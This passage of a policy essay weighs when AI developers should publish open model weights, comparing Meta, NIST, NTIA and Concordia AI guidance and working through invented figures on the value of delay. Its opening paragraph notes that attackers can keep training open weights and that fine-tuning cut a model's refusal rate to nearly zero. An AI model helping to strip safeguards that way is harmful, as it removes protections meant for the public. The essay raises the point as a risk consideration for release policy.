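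Meta may deploy a high-risk model only if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. For open weights, it has to assume that attackers can continue training the model. Refusals are unlikely to reduce the risk enough, given that OpenAI reduced gpt-oss's refusal rate to nearly zero by fine-tuning it. Read literally, the policy would keep a high-risk model's weights private in most cases, even though Meta has removed the words "Do not release".

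| Guidance | Likely result if the new model adds 2 units to 148 |
|---|---|
| NTIA | Little reason to restrict this model |
| NIST | Publish if the developer can tolerate 2 units plus a margin of safety |
| Meta | Keep the weights private if the model is a material factor in a catastrophe, unless safeguards survive further training |
| Concordia AI and Z.ai | Suspend the release if the model crosses a red line, even if other models already have |

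Meta may not apply its policy this strictly. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the company wanted to make sure open versions of its new models did not add new levels of safety risk, which sounds like a test of marginal risk. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that Meta planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market. Meta has promised to explain its decision in a report with each major release, so readers should be able to see which test it used.

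Withholding the new model in this example would prevent only 2 units of harm. The other 148 units are mainly a reason for governments to fund better defences and for developers to agree on shared limits. A developer should still report both figures, because small increases in harm add up across releases.

### Benefits and the value of waiting

Benefits, like harms, count only to the extent that they exceed the baseline. Concordia AI and Z.ai sort the benefits into four categories: outside scrutiny, research, wider use and the spread of power. Meta also considers benefits but acknowledges that measuring them involves subjective judgement. Even a large net benefit doesn't settle whether to release a model, because the harm may fall on people who don't benefit.

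A simple comparison of benefits and harms leaves out the irreversibility of publishing a model's weights. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model would bring 40 units of benefit in each of two six-month periods. There is an 80% chance that it would cause 10 units of harm per period and a 20% chance that it would cause 120. The expected harm is 32 units per period (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 120), so publishing has an expected net benefit of 8 units per period, or 16 in total.

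If the developer waits one period and learns which case is true, it can publish only if the harm is low. It gains nothing in the first period and has an 80% chance of gaining 30 in the second, for an expected gain of 24.

| Choice | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Wait, then publish only if harm is low | 0 | 24 | 24 |
| Sell access now, withdraw it if harm is high | 8 | 24 | 32 |

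Waiting is better than publishing now, even though publishing now has a positive expected value, because a developer can publish later but can't take the weights back. Selling access is better still in this example because the developer can learn from real use and then withdraw the model. That row assumes that a closed service is as useful as the weights, which is often untrue for people who need privacy or want to study the model's internals.

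The advantage of waiting depends on what the developer learns during the delay. If tests in that time would catch a dangerous model only half the time, waiting is worth 16, the same as publishing now. If they would reveal nothing, waiting is worth 8. A developer that announces a delay should therefore explain what it expects to learn and how that could change its decision.

Waiting can also reduce the harm itself because, as Thinking Machines points out, a model held back today can become less risky as the world around it changes. If defenders with early access could halve the harm before the second period, expected harm would fall to 16 and waiting would be worth 24, even if nobody learned which case was true.

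### What delay costs

That last calculation assumes that defenders would not make the same repairs after immediate publication. If they would, publishing now would bring 8 units in the first period and 24 in the second, which is better than waiting. Publication also reaches defenders whom no early-access programme would invite, and an attack they could have stopped cannot be undone any more than a release can. Delay is easier to justify when a few companies can make most of the important repairs, as with browsers, than when thousands of organisations each need the model to repair their own software.

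Holding back models also leaves more power with the companies that control the best ones. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in an essay that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI, according to Fortune. Meta competes with those companies, but the concern doesn't depend on its motives. Thinking Machines warns that without strong open models, expertise could become concentrated in a few laboratories. Delaying one model by six months would probably add little to this concentration, but a rule that kept every leading model closed could add a great deal. The harm from a general policy is therefore larger than the effect of one decision suggests.

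If one developer withholds a model, others may still publish theirs. Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China's progress and would lead more of the world to build on Chinese models. This is an argument against a permanent halt, but even a short delay could have lasting effects if universities and companies choose another model and never switch back.

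In the example, suppose a rival will publish an equivalent model at the start of the second period whatever this developer does. Waiting is worth only 8, because the developer gives up the first period's net benefit and cannot prevent any harm in the second. If the chance of such a release is 50%, waiting and publishing now are both worth 16. But if early access lets defenders make repairs they would not otherwise have made, and those repairs halve the harm in the second period, waiting is worth 24 even when the rival is certain to publish.
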